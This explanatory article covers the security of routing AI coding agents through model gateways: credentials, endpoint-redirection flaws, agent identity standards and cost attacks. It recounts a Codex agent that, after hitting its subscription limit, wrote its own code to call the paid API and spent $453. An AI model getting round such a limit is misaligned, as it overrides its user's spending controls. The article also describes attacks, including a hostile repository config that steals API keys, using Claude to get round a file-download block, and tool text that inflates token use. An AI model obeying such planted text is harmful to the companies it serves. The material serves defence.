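# Security implications of giving AI coding agents access to enterprise model endpoints through a gateway

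## What a model gateway is and how a coding agent uses it

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands in a loop to finish a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. The agent runs on a developer's laptop or on a company server. The model usually runs on a model provider's machines, and the agent reaches it over the internet at a model endpoint. A model endpoint is the network address where a model accepts requests and returns responses.

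Many companies place their own server, called a gateway, on that route. It receives the agents' model requests, authenticates them, forwards them to a provider and relays the responses. It also keeps a log and usually holds the API keys through which the company is billed for the models. Vendors and researchers also use the names LLM gateway, AI gateway, proxy and router for much the same thing.

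Companies have long put similar servers in front of other kinds of traffic, but a gateway matters more for security when it serves coding agents, because the responses contain commands. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, whereas a coding agent runs commands from the response on a machine that holds the company's source code, often with the developer's own permissions. Whoever operates the gateway can read these commands before they reach company machines and, in principle, block them, so attackers have a strong reason to want control of it.

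### One task, message by message

Anthropic explains the loop inside Claude Code with the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a source file in the developer's project. This ordinary programming task takes four passes through the loop.

After the developer types a prompt, the agent program builds the first request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what this request contains in Codex, and Claude Code sends much the same content. The *instructions* are a long text about how the agent should work, which normally ships with the program. The *tools* list the actions the model can take, each with a name, a description and the form its arguments must take. One tool runs shell commands, another updates a task plan, and others come from outside services the developer has connected. The *input* is the conversation so far. At the start it contains a note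 on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the developer or the project, the working directory, and finally the prompt. At this point the model has little more than the file's name, auth.ts, and none of its code.

The response arrives as a stream of small events that together contain a tool call, a structured instruction, such as a shell command or file edit, for the agent program to execute. In Codex's format, the tool call contains the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier. Here the command is `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The agent program on the developer's machine, not the model, runs the command and collects the output, which shows three failures.

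Whether the program asks a person first depends on its settings. Claude Code can ask the developer to approve each call, run listed tools or command patterns without asking, accept file edits automatically, or skip approval altogether, an option that Anthropic reserves for containers and other isolated environments. An autonomous mode is a setting in which the agent executes tool calls without asking a person to approve each one. When a person refuses a call or a rule blocks it, the program sends the refusal to the model in place of the tool's result, and the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

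The second request repeats the first and adds the tool call and its output, which share the identifier. The second response contains two more tool calls, to read auth.ts and its test file. The third request carries the full text of both files, and this is when the company's source code leaves the developer's machine. The third response contains an edit to auth.ts and a second `npm test`, and the program carries out both. All three tests pass, and the fourth request includes that result. The fourth response is a sentence telling the developer that the tests pass. The loop stops because this response contains no tool call.

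That makes five tool calls over four requests. A larger job, such as refactoring a module, can take dozens, and Bolin says there can be hundreds between one user message and the next. If every request repeats everything before it, the total amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. In January 2026 Codex worked this way by design despite that growth, partly so that OpenAI would not have to store conversations for customers who had opted out of data retention.

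OpenAI has since documented a WebSocket mode, in which the agent keeps one connection open and sends only the new items plus the identifier of the previous response. The server holds the earlier state for that connection, as OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* describes. OpenAI reports that tasks with twenty or more tool calls finished up to roughly 40% faster. Codex's telemetry, listed in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, already counts WebSocket requests and fallbacks from them to ordinary HTTP. Under the older scheme, a single late request contained nearly the whole transcript of the task, whereas in WebSocket mode a gateway has to piece together the messages itself to determine what a given command was for.

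### The gateway in the path

Sending an agent's requests through a gateway takes very little work. Claude Code needs a base address and a credential, which either the developer or an administrator can supply. Codex has a one-line setting for the address. Stanford University IT's *OpenAI Codex CLI Setup* gives the whole configuration in a few lines, which direct requests to the university's server and use a university key.

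Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway* describes what happens to each request after that. The sequence below adds the encryption details.

1. The agent opens an encrypted connection to the gateway. The encryption ends there, since the gateway is the named destination, and the gateway recovers the request in plain text.
2. The gateway reads the gateway key, a secret it has issued to that user or agent, and works out whose request this is.
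3. It applies whatever rules the company has set on access and spending.
4. It attaches the provider key, the secret with which it pays for and uses the provider's models.
5. It opens a second encrypted connection, to the provider, and sends the request over it.
6. The response returns over the second connection, and the gateway relays it over the first.

Even when both connections are encrypted, the gateway holds the exchange in unencrypted form between them. Cloudflare, a network services company, sells a gateway that scans the bodies of requests and responses for secrets and customer data, which requires unencrypted text, according to Cloudflare's *Coding agents*. A small part of the exchange can stay encrypted at the gateway. Codex's requests include records of the model's reasoning, and Bolin shows that each record has a readable summary and an encrypted body that OpenAI's servers can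 decrypt. When a conversation grows too long, Codex also replaces the older messages with a shorter list that includes a similar encrypted item. The gateway can still read new commands, file contents and command outputs.

Anthropic states that Claude Code treats a gateway at its base URL as if it were Anthropic's own API, and that it cannot detect which provider the gateway forwards requests to.

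Claude Code reads each response event by event as it arrives, and it stalls if the gateway holds the response back until it is complete. When response scanning is on, however, Cloudflare's gateway waits for the full response so that it can check all of it before returning any, which delays the developer. For traffic where that delay matters, Cloudflare suggests scanning only the requests. Anthropic tells operators to inspect traffic without modifying it, because rewriting or redacting a request breaks features that rely on matching headers and fields.

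Scanning only requests is sensible for catching secrets on their way out, which is the scanner's main job. It would be close to useless for catching commands, because they travel in the responses. A gateway that scans only requests first examines `npm test` in the next request, alongside its output, after the command has already run.

### Servers that resemble a model gateway

An ordinary API gateway usually checks, counts and routes the calls that other programs make to a company's own services. A model gateway mostly handles calls going out to an external provider. It has to handle model request formats, relay long streams, and count tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. The two differ in function, and one product can do both jobs. Anthropic accepts any gateway that exposes one of its supported formats, including one that a company already runs for another purpose.

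A network proxy forwards connections of any kind, and when the traffic is encrypted it can normally see only the destination and volume. A company may well use both a proxy and a gateway, in which case Claude Code sends its requests to the gateway through the proxy, as Anthropic notes. A proxy becomes more like a gateway when the company installs its own certificate on its machines so that the proxy can decrypt traffic. *Coding Agents*, part of the documentation for another gateway product, AISIX, describes two arrangements. Agents either call the gateway directly or keep using the official addresses of their services and connect through a forward proxy that the operator manages. If that proxy also decrypts traffic, it can read as much as a gateway can, and the agent's settings need not name it as the model endpoint.

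MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and data, such as a ticket system or a database. When a model's response calls one of these tools, the agent program typically contacts the tool's server itself, over a connection separate from the model traffic. An MCP gateway sits on that connection and handles the query and reply directly. From this exchange, the model gateway receives only the tool call in one response and the reported result in the next request. The data-platform company Databricks offers both gateways under one name, and its *AI governance with Unity Gateway* presents models, agents, MCP servers and tools as things to govern from a single control plane. A shell command on a laptop uses neither connection, so neither gateway can observe it directly.

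A commodity router is a gateway run by an outside reseller or volunteer rather than by the user's organisation or a contracted supplier. It follows the same six steps described above, and a developer switches to it by changing the same base address. Whoever runs a gateway holds the plain text, and a company can discipline its own staff or sue a supplier but can do neither to an anonymous reseller. Evidence of dishonest commodity routers therefore shows what any gateway is technically able to do, but is of little use for estimating how often a company's own gateway does it.

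### Why companies adopt one

Anthropic lists five things that a gateway puts in one place: credentials, usage tracking, cost controls, audit logs and the choice of provider. Cloudflare and Databricks offer nearly the same functions. Much of this is bookkeeping, so the typical gateway is probably best understood as an administrative tool that also has some security functions.

The clearest security gain from a gateway is that it keeps the provider key on a server. Without one, developers' machines hold credentials that can be used to spend the company's money with a provider. Anthropic advises giving each developer a separate gateway key, so that when someone leaves, the company can revoke only that person's key. What a thief can still do with a stolen gateway key depends on the limits set on it. Databricks' *Integrate coding agents with model provider services* describes a beta feature in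 which the gateway supplies the stored provider credential with each request, so the agent never handles it. Cloudflare does something similar for Codex, which holds a Cloudflare token instead of an OpenAI key.

A gateway does not guarantee any of this. In the Claude Code setup that Cloudflare documented as of June 2026, the developer kept an Anthropic key on their machine and sent it through the gateway with a gateway token. The gateway's logs and rate limits work in this setup, but the provider key is still on the laptop.

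Controlling spending may be the stronger motive. In *Governing coding agent sprawl with Unity Gateway*, Shah, Mathur and colleagues describe agents as "becoming a top R&D cost driver" and offer administrators alerts, hard limits and a single budget for each developer across all tools. They put the limit at the gateway because Databricks' own developers move between Cursor, Codex, Claude Code and other agents, often using several at once, so no single tool's console shows a person's total spending.

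A gateway can log only metadata about each request, or it can also log the full requests and responses. Cloudflare's dashboard shows each request with its model, token count and latency, which is enough to bill a department for its usage. Databricks also offers tables that store the requests and responses themselves for audit. Someone investigating why an agent deleted a directory needs these fuller logs, but they contain source code and perhaps secrets, so they must be protected too.

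A gateway also lets a company manage the choice of model centrally instead of on each developer's machine. According to Anthropic, a company with a suitable gateway can change provider without changing developers' settings, and Anthropic's own gateway can restrict each group of staff to a list of permitted models. Databricks' *Tutorial* on controlling a coding agent's model access uses a launcher that signs the developer in and writes each agent's configuration file, so nobody has to copy keys and addresses by hand. OpenAI's Codex works with any endpoint that implements OpenAI's request format, and OpenAI documents a setting that makes Codex fetch a fresh token from a helper program at regular intervals instead of using a fixed key.

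These conveniences require the company to run one more system. Claude Code gains features with each release, and Anthropic warns that they break if the gateway fails to forward them. Product documentation is good evidence of what a gateway offers, but it doesn't show how much misuse the gateway catches.

### The argument in five premises

Shah and colleagues promise "centralized control over your AI agents". What a model gateway carries is requests to models and the responses to them, and control over those is a smaller thing than control over agents. Getting from one to the other takes an argument, which sales material rarely spells out. It has five premises:

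1. The gateway is honest and uncompromised.
2. All model traffic passes through it.
3. What passes shows what the agent does.
4. An observer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones.
5. The verdict comes in time.

Therefore, the organisation can see misuse and stop it.

Probably no real deployment strictly satisfies all five. It is more useful to find out how far each one holds and what fails when it doesn't. A failed test shows where the problem is.

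The first premise matters because the gateway sits between the provider that produced `npm test` and the program that will run it, and the agent cannot see the provider's side. A company can do a good deal about the second premise. Anthropic provides a managed setting that makes Claude Code refuse any destination except the company's gateway, although Anthropic also states that cloud sessions are not part of a gateway deployment.

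The third premise is weaker than it sounds, because `npm test` runs whatever script the project has defined under that name. In this example the gateway never receives the file that defines the script, so its log contains only the two-word command and the output that the agent program sent back. The fourth premise is not much stronger here, because the same command would appear in the log whether or not someone had tampered with the script.

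For the fifth, the gateway can stop the command only after it receives the provider's response and before it forwards that response to the agent. In autonomous mode, the agent runs the command as soon as it receives it, and the next request includes the result.

Some of the premises matter more than others. If only the fifth fails, the company still has a record it can use to reconstruct the damage, but if the first fails, that record is suspect too, because the gateway wrote it.

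## The credentials an agent holds and what each one permits

A credential is any secret or signed token that a server accepts as grounds for granting a request. A coding agent on a developer's laptop can usually reach two very different sorts. The gateway key lets it send requests to the model, while other credentials give access to other systems, such as the token it uses to push code to the company's repository or a cloud key stored in a configuration file. If the company revokes the gateway key, the agent stops at its next request to the model, but the other credentials still work.

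Model credentials let their holder make paid model calls. They include the provider key, the gateway key, and the token a developer gets by signing in to the provider, which the gateway forwards instead of attaching its own key. Action credentials let their holder read or change resources such as a repository, a cloud account or a production database.

In the auth.ts task, the agent presented a model credential four times, once per request. The two runs of `npm test` didn't need one; they ran under the developer's account on her machine. If the tests had connected to a database, they would have used whatever password the project keeps for it.

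A gateway can take provider keys off laptops, but the repository token stays on the laptop because a `git push` doesn't pass through the gateway. An MCP gateway can hold credentials for the tools it brokers, such as a ticket system, but not for commands the agent runs in a shell. A vendor's promise to remove keys from developers' machines may therefore cover only some of them.

Companies often handle action credentials carelessly. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how people run agents locally under their own user accounts for convenience, which gives the agents the accounts' broad access. It adds that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, Markdown files and logs. The post draws on public comments and talks with industry and gives no counts, so it is evidence that these practices are familiar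 but doesn't establish how common they are.

Action credentials can also reach the gateway by accident. If the agent reads a configuration file that contains a database password, its next request includes the password, and a gateway that logs full requests stores a copy.

### Scope, lifetime, revocability and attribution

Four properties determine how much harm a stolen credential can do.

A credential's *scope* is the set of actions it permits, the resources it permits them on, and the limits on their use. A gateway key's scope is usually a list of models and a spending cap. A plain API key tends to give access to everything the service offers.

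*Lifetime* is the time from when a credential is issued until servers stop accepting it. The effective lifetime can be longer than the printed expiry suggests. If a helper program on the laptop automatically renews a one-hour token, anyone who controls the laptop can keep getting new tokens until the credential the helper uses to renew them stops working.

*Revocability* is how quickly the issuer can end a credential early and how much legitimate work stops as a result. An administrator can delete a key in a minute, but may well hesitate to do it on a working day if 200 people share that key.

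*Attribution* is how precisely a usage record identifies who acted. Most API keys are bearer credentials, which a server accepts from anyone who presents them. A log of their use therefore shows whose key was used, but the reader has to infer who used it.

The table compares four common or proposed arrangements. The entries describe typical settings, and an administrator can improve some of them, such as by giving a shared gateway key an expiry date.

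| Arrangement | Scope | Lifetime | Revocability | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared provider key | Whatever the provider lets that key do | Usually no expiry | Stops every developer | The company |
| Shared gateway key | The gateway's permitted models and one pooled limit | Usually no expiry | Stops every developer, but the provider key can stay | The team |
| Gateway key per person | One person's models and limit | Often until the person leaves | Stops one person | One person, whichever agent they use |
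| Short-lived token per agent session | One session's models and limit | Minutes or hours | Stops one session, and expiry often comes first | One session and the person who started it |

### One theft under each arrangement

Suppose a company has 200 developers. At 18:00 on a Friday, a thief copies the agent's configuration folder from the laptop of one developer, Maya. The security team notices at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later.

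If the folder contains a shared provider key, the thief can call the provider directly from anywhere, using any model or other function the key permits, and may resell the access. These calls bypass the gateway, so its log doesn't record them. The provider's records show only the company's key, so the leak could have come from any of the 200 developers or anyone else who ever held it. On Monday the company must replace the key on every machine, and any delay extends the exposure beyond 63 hours.

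A thief with a shared gateway key has to go through the gateway, which may not accept connections from outside the company's network. If it does, the company's model list and spending limit apply, and the log can include the thief's prompts. But the limit has to cover 200 people's normal work, so a weekend of abuse could easily fit within it. The log records only the team's name, so investigators have to work from network addresses and times. Revoking the key still interrupts everyone who uses it.

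If each person has their own gateway key, the thief can spend only up to Maya's limit, and on Monday the company revokes one key and interrupts only one developer. Individual keys also make attribution more precise, but here the log wrongly attributes 63 hours of requests to Maya, who may have to show that she was somewhere else.

A one-hour session token expires by 19:00 on Friday, long before anyone notices the theft. The log ties each request to a session that Maya started, so requests from a second address, or after she closed the laptop, should stand out. This assumes that the thief took only the token. If the folder also contained the sign-in state that the agent uses to get new tokens, the thief can keep getting them until the company revokes that state as well, and the result is close to that of stealing a personal gateway key.

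Proof of possession makes a stolen token harder to use. The agent holds a private key and signs a short proof for each request, and the server rejects a token that arrives without a fresh proof. NIST recommends one such protocol, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), as a remedy for many token thefts. A thief who copies both the token and the private key can still use the token, so *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping the key in hardware on machines that support it.

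Maya's laptop also held a token for the company's repository. If the thief took that token too, they can clone the code under any of the four arrangements, and the evidence is in the repository server's log. Replacing every shared key with a session token would greatly improve how the company manages model access, but it would not affect the thief's access to the repository.

### Endpoint redirection

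An attacker can obtain a model credential without copying anything from the laptop. An agent sends its key with every request to whatever address is in its settings. Endpoint redirection changes that address to a server the attacker controls, so the agent sends its requests and key there. The same setting is used to route requests through a gateway, and encryption does not prevent either the gateway or the attacker's server from reading them.

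In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, describe a flaw in Claude Code that exposed the user's API key (CVE-2026-21852). Claude Code reads some settings from a file in the project's repository, so that everyone who clones the project gets the same configuration. This file could also set the endpoint address. When they set the address to their own intercepting proxy and started Claude Code, it sent several requests before they could answer the dialog that asks whether the user trusts the folder. The requests contained file names and recent commit messages, and each had the full API key in its header. A developer who cloned a hostile repository and started Claude Code in it would have sent the key to the attacker without approving anything.

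An attacker can deliver the file in a pull request next to useful code, in an attractive public project, or through a colleague's compromised account. Donenfeld and Vanunu think reviewers tend to let it pass because they regard configuration as metadata. That seems right, since few people read a settings file as closely as a change to the login code.

They then tested what a thief could do with a stolen Anthropic key. Anthropic lets a team group its keys in a workspace with shared file storage, and any key in the workspace can work with the stored files. The service blocks downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers had Claude copy a file and then downloaded the copy, which matched the original. A thief could also delete files, add poisoned ones or fill the team's 100 GB quota. An Anthropic key for a workspace that contains files is therefore both a model credential and an action credential,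 and a company that thinks of it only as a billing code will underestimate the damage from its theft.

Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025 and says Anthropic fixed it on 28 December, but The Hacker News (2026) dates the corrected version, 2.0.65, to January 2026. The Hacker News rates the flaw's severity at 5.3 out of 10, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-3758 · Anthropic · Claude-Code* (2026) rates it at 7.5. The higher score assumes that the attack needs no action by the user, although the user still has to fetch the repository and start Claude Code in it. The user does not have to respond to the trust dialog.

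After the fix, Claude Code sends no request until the user has accepted the dialog. Donenfeld and Vanunu describe this as deferring the redirection until the user consents, so a developer who accepts the dialog out of habit may be no better off. NIST warns about this habit and compares it to people approving a fraudulent login after repeated prompts on their phone. Anthropic's managed setting that ties Claude Code to the enterprise's gateway is a stronger defence because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

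A gateway would have reduced the loss, because the attacker would have received a gateway key. That key is useless to someone who cannot connect to the gateway, and it gives no access to workspace files unless the gateway also forwards file requests. In the Cloudflare setup that left an Anthropic key on the laptop beside the gateway token, a redirected agent would presumably have sent the attacker both. Proof of possession would also help, since the real gateway should reject a proof created for the attacker's address, but it would not keep the contents of the requests secret.

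Redirection also makes the second premise false, that all model traffic passes through the gateway. Redirected requests never reach the gateway, so the only sign of them in its log is a period without requests from the developer, which also happens every day in normal use.

The LangSmith flaw of 2025 worked on the same principle. LangSmith is LangChain's platform for building and monitoring applications that use language models, and its Prompt Hub is a public library of ready-made prompts and agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security firm Noma found that an attacker could publish an agent there with a malicious proxy already configured. Anyone who adopted the agent and ran it sent their traffic through the attacker's server. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* lists OpenAI keys, uploaded files and voice inputs among the data the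 attacker could collect. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8, and LangChain patched it.

In both cases, the victim received the address inside something people share for convenience. The Claude Code user only had to start the program, and the leak happened at startup, before the trust dialog. The LangSmith user had to choose a stranger's agent and run it, but the attacker could then collect prompts and files for as long as the agent stayed in use. The user has no reason to stop using the agent if the proxy passes requests on to the real model.

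Patching one product does not remove the problem. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582*, a 2026 advisory on LangSmith's software library, describes how a prompt that an application downloads from the hub can again point its model client to an attacker's address or proxy. The advisory adds that someone with a leaked LangSmith key can plant such a prompt inside the victim's own organisation, where the library loads it without an extra warning. The attacker can thus use one stolen credential to collect others. Companies should probably protect the endpoint address as they would a password, and let only an administrator change it.

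### Proposals for agent identity

The remedies so far depend on issuing agents their own credentials rather than letting them use a person's. NIST and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, are still working out how to do this.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products. In its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents inside enterprises, with software development and deployment as one of three candidate use cases. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user who delegated authority to it, and tie each logged action to the agent that took it. They also ask how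 anyone can grant an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. This is particularly difficult for coding agents, because a developer who asks for a bug fix rarely knows in advance which commands the fix will require.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still describes the demonstration project as planned. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE invites comments on a rolling basis. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. These guidelines apply to agents' tokens as well as people's.

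*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out ten design principles. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. A practice guide with worked examples is to follow.

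The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division AWS and the identity firm Okta, is more specific. It treats an agent as a *workload*, a running program that needs to identify itself to other programs. Each agent must have exactly one identifier and a credential cryptographically bound to that identifier. The credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. A provisioning system checks the agent's software and surroundings, issues the credential while the agent is running, and renews it automatically. To act for a user, the agent obtains a limited access token through OAuth 2.0, the widely used standard for delegating access. The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern" because they convey no identity, are often long-lived and are hard to replace.

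Almost none of this machinery is new. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, attributes the problem to "an assembly gap" rather than missing standards. That explanation is plausible for agents on cloud servers, where a platform can attest to what it is running, but less convincing for agents on laptops. NIST acknowledges that local agents make a central register of identities hard to maintain and that they encourage people to store static credentials in files.

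Two programs can prove their identities to each other when they open an encrypted connection, but a gateway ends one connection and opens another, so the agent's proof doesn't reach the provider. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the agent sign each message instead, since a signature can pass through the gateway intact. Most gateways, however, replace the agent's key with the provider key, and the provider then knows only which company is calling. The gateway's log may be the only record that links a model request to a person, which makes the first premise, that the gateway is honest and uncompromised, more important.

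The draft requires that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials or those for its tools, so that nobody can trick it into disclosing them. This rule is especially hard for coding agents to follow, because a model that can retrieve any file on a laptop can retrieve the one containing passwords. On the working group's mailing list, Bu favours separating the model that plans from the component that uses credentials. That component would still apply its own, narrower policy even if an outsider's text misleads the planning model.

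The IETF group on workload identity has adopted the draft, and in September 2026 a successor under the group's own name replaced Kasselman and colleagues' version. It is still an internet draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless someone renews it. Related drafts are at an earlier stage. One of them, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), by an Anthropic employee, adapts the scheme to platforms that host many agents per customer and gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. For now, a company that wants a separate token for each agent session has to build that from existing products.

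### Whether an agent that acts as its user needs its own identity

When a developer reads and approves each command an agent runs, she mostly does not have the problem these proposals solve. The agent works on her instructions, on her machine, with her permissions. Nobody issues an identity to a compiler or a shell script, and she is responsible if one of them deletes something. A log entry with her name on it correctly identifies who was responsible for the agent's command, because she was there and approved it.

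When an agent runs in autonomous mode under its user's account, the log may not show who or what caused an action. Suppose a command under Maya's account deletes a table in the production database. Maya may have typed it, her agent may have run it as part of a task she set, the agent may have followed text that an outsider planted in a file, or a thief may have used her password. The database's log could be the same in every case, but the company would need to talk to Maya in the first, narrow the agent's permissions in the second, search the repository for the planted text in the third, and change the password in the fourth. NIST describes this problem in terms of non-repudiation, which means being able to prove who took an action even if they deny it. An agent that runs commands with its user's authority undermines that proof.

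The user's permissions are better understood as a ceiling for the agent, though the objection also treats them as the right level. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user, and must stay within that user's permissions, from agents triggered by a schedule or event with no user involved. It advises companies to separate agent permissions from human ones. Maya may need the right to delete production tables twice a year, but her agent almost certainly doesn't need it to fix a failing test. If the agent has its own identity, the company can withhold that right, or cut the agent off, without locking Maya out. Under Kasselman and colleagues' scheme, the agent authenticates as itself, and the audit trail also records the user it acts for.

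The objection is right that an agent's separate identity can be only a label. An agent with its own token that runs inside Maya's account can still read her repository key and saved passwords, and if it uses them, the logs will again show her name. A separate identity is effective only when the agent runs where it cannot reach her credentials, such as in a tightly controlled container, which NIST suggests for local agents. A company that can manage only a separate identity or a container this year should probably start with the container and put in it only the action credentials that the task requires.

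## Cost, quotas and stolen model access when many agents share a gateway

When a gateway key is stolen or an agent gets stuck in a loop, the company usually loses money first. The amount depends on how quickly an agent can spend.

### Why agents use so many tokens

Suppose a task takes *n* requests. The first contains *c* tokens, and each later one repeats the one before and adds *k* more. The total number of input tokens is then

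*nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2

With *c* = 20,000 for the instructions, tool descriptions and prompt, *k* = 2,000 and *n* = 50, the first term is 1 million and the second is 2.45 million. The agent therefore sends 3.45 million input tokens. The last request contains all the distinct text in the task, but that is only 118,000 tokens, so the model has processed each token about 29 times on average. A task of 100 requests would take 11.9 million input tokens, nearly three and a half times as many.

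These values are realistic. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers' daily work. When the context grew between requests, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. The agent program had to shorten the conversation in only about one session in ten.

Caching lowers the price of input because the provider keeps its processed form of the start of the conversation and charges roughly a tenth of the normal rate for tokens it can reuse. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching doesn't change how many tokens the model processes. Zhu and colleagues list GPT-5.5's rates as $5 per million fresh tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones. At those rates, the input for the 50-request task costs $17.25 without caching. With perfect caching, it costs $2.26, because the company pays the full rate once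 for each of the 118,000 distinct tokens ($0.59) and the cached rate for the other 3.33 million ($1.67).

Real caching comes fairly close to this. In the developers' sessions, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, and reading them still made up 59.5% of the total cost. Most misses came after the cached copy expired while the developer paused to read or think. The median session cost $0.61 and the mean was $9.70, but one in a hundred sessions cost $178 or more.

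### Runaway loops

An agent can waste a lot of money with no attacker involved. freeCodeCamp's *How to build a production safe agent loop* reports that a Claude Code loop spent between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025, and that a group of four agents later ran for eleven days and cost $47,000 before anyone noticed. The width of the first range suggests that it is an estimate rather than a billed amount. AI Productivity's *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* describes a smaller case, in which a developer told Claude to check for new pull requests every 30 minutes and went to bed. The check ran 46 times in 26 hours and, together with a second session left open, cost about $6,000. The half-hour gaps probably raised the cost, since a cached conversation may last only five minutes.

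Vaughan (2026) describes a catalogue that sorts 63 budget overruns between 2023 and 2026 by cause. In some, an agent retried a failed tool call indefinitely. In others, an agent started several subagents and gave each one the parent's full budget, so three of them could spend three times what the user had allowed. A budget on the gateway key prevents this second kind of overrun if the subagents all use the same key, because the gateway adds up their spending regardless of how the agent program tracks it.

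A limit on a model key works only while the agent keeps using that key. An agent that can find a second credential can get around the limit without any bad intent. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* describes a user who had forbidden the agent to use the ChatGPT website but hadn't mentioned the API, which charges by the token. When the subscription ran out, the agent wrote its own program to call the API and spent $453 in a day.

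### Attacks that make an agent spend

An outsider can also cause the waste deliberately. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary MCP tool servers by rewriting only the text that the model reads, such as argument descriptions and status messages. When the agent calls an altered tool, the server returns a message that the job is still in progress and that the next call must contain a long piece of filler. After a set number of calls, it returns the genuine result. A limit on the length of each response doesn't prevent this, because the tokens are spread over several responses.

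The tests covered six models and 464 tasks from two public collections. Output rose at least 65-fold for every model, and 658-fold in the most extreme case. The user would often notice nothing wrong with the answer. On one collection, Llama 3.3 70B ran up the cost and still solved the task 96.2% of the time, against a normal success rate of 98.1%. The weakest result was 76.3%, against a normal rate of 95.4%.

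The 658-fold increase would add little to the cost of a single task. That model normally used 87 output tokens per task and used 57,255 under attack, which would cost around $1.50 at the $25 to $30 per million tokens that Zhu and colleagues list for leading models. But if 200 developers' agents each called such a tool 20 times a day, the company would lose about $6,000 a day. The experiment used a simulator and tasks that needed only one tool, so it doesn't establish how a coding agent in the middle of a long job would respond.

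Two models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, and a self-check prompt given to the agent, each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because nothing in the text looks harmful. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the loss, but the attack tended to use up whatever the cap allowed.

### Stolen access and its resale

*LLMjacking* is the use of someone else's model access without permission. Sysdig, the security company that coined the term, applies it to access through exposed endpoints as well as stolen credentials. Much of the demand comes from commodity routers, which can undercut the official price if they don't pay for the models. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes discounts of 70% to 90%.

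Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, has handled cases in which a reseller began using an exposed credential within minutes and the victim owed nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. A thief with a privileged developer account can also remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* lists recent losses of nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000, the largest of which may well be the same case.

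The best-known smaller case involves a team of three developers in Mexico who normally paid Google $180 a month for Gemini. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that their account ran up $82,314.44 in 48 hours in February 2026. The figure comes from a developer's Reddit post, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*.

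None of this shows how common such thefts are. Unit 42 and Okta don't name the victims, both sell products to prevent such thefts, and victims rarely publicise a theft as small as $40. Okta searched a free sample of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found 24 API keys for AI services that still worked. That is few per machine, but at least one of the computers was infected through a pirated game, and developers' laptops presumably hold more keys than the average computer.

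### What attackers do with decoys

A thief can use a company's models without a key if the gateway accepts requests from anyone and attaches the provider key itself. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up decoys that looked like servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machines. The decoys recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to the company's *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs*.

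Of these, 80,469 came from two internet addresses in eleven days, starting on 28 December. They tried more than 73 model endpoints in OpenAI's and Google's request formats, apparently looking for misconfigured proxies that would give access to paid models. The test prompts were harmless. The most common was "hi", and another asked how many states the United States has. GreyNoise thinks a professional group was compiling a list of targets. A separate campaign tried to make servers connect to outside addresses, and GreyNoise attributes it to security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

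Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so the 91,403 sessions are good evidence that people are looking for open gateways and of how they do it. They are weak evidence about victims because they are visits rather than break-ins. Also, 88% of them probably came from a single operation. The sessions don't show how many real gateways are open or what the visitors would have done with one. A gateway that accepts connections only from inside the company's network would not have received these probes, although an attacker who had taken over an employee's laptop could still reach it.

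### One quota for everyone

Providers limit how much an account can use in a given time. When a company's agents and products call a provider through the same account, they share a quota, and a burst of requests from one can block the rest. Google sets rate limits and spending caps for the whole billing account, so moving the agents to a separate project may not be enough to protect a production service.

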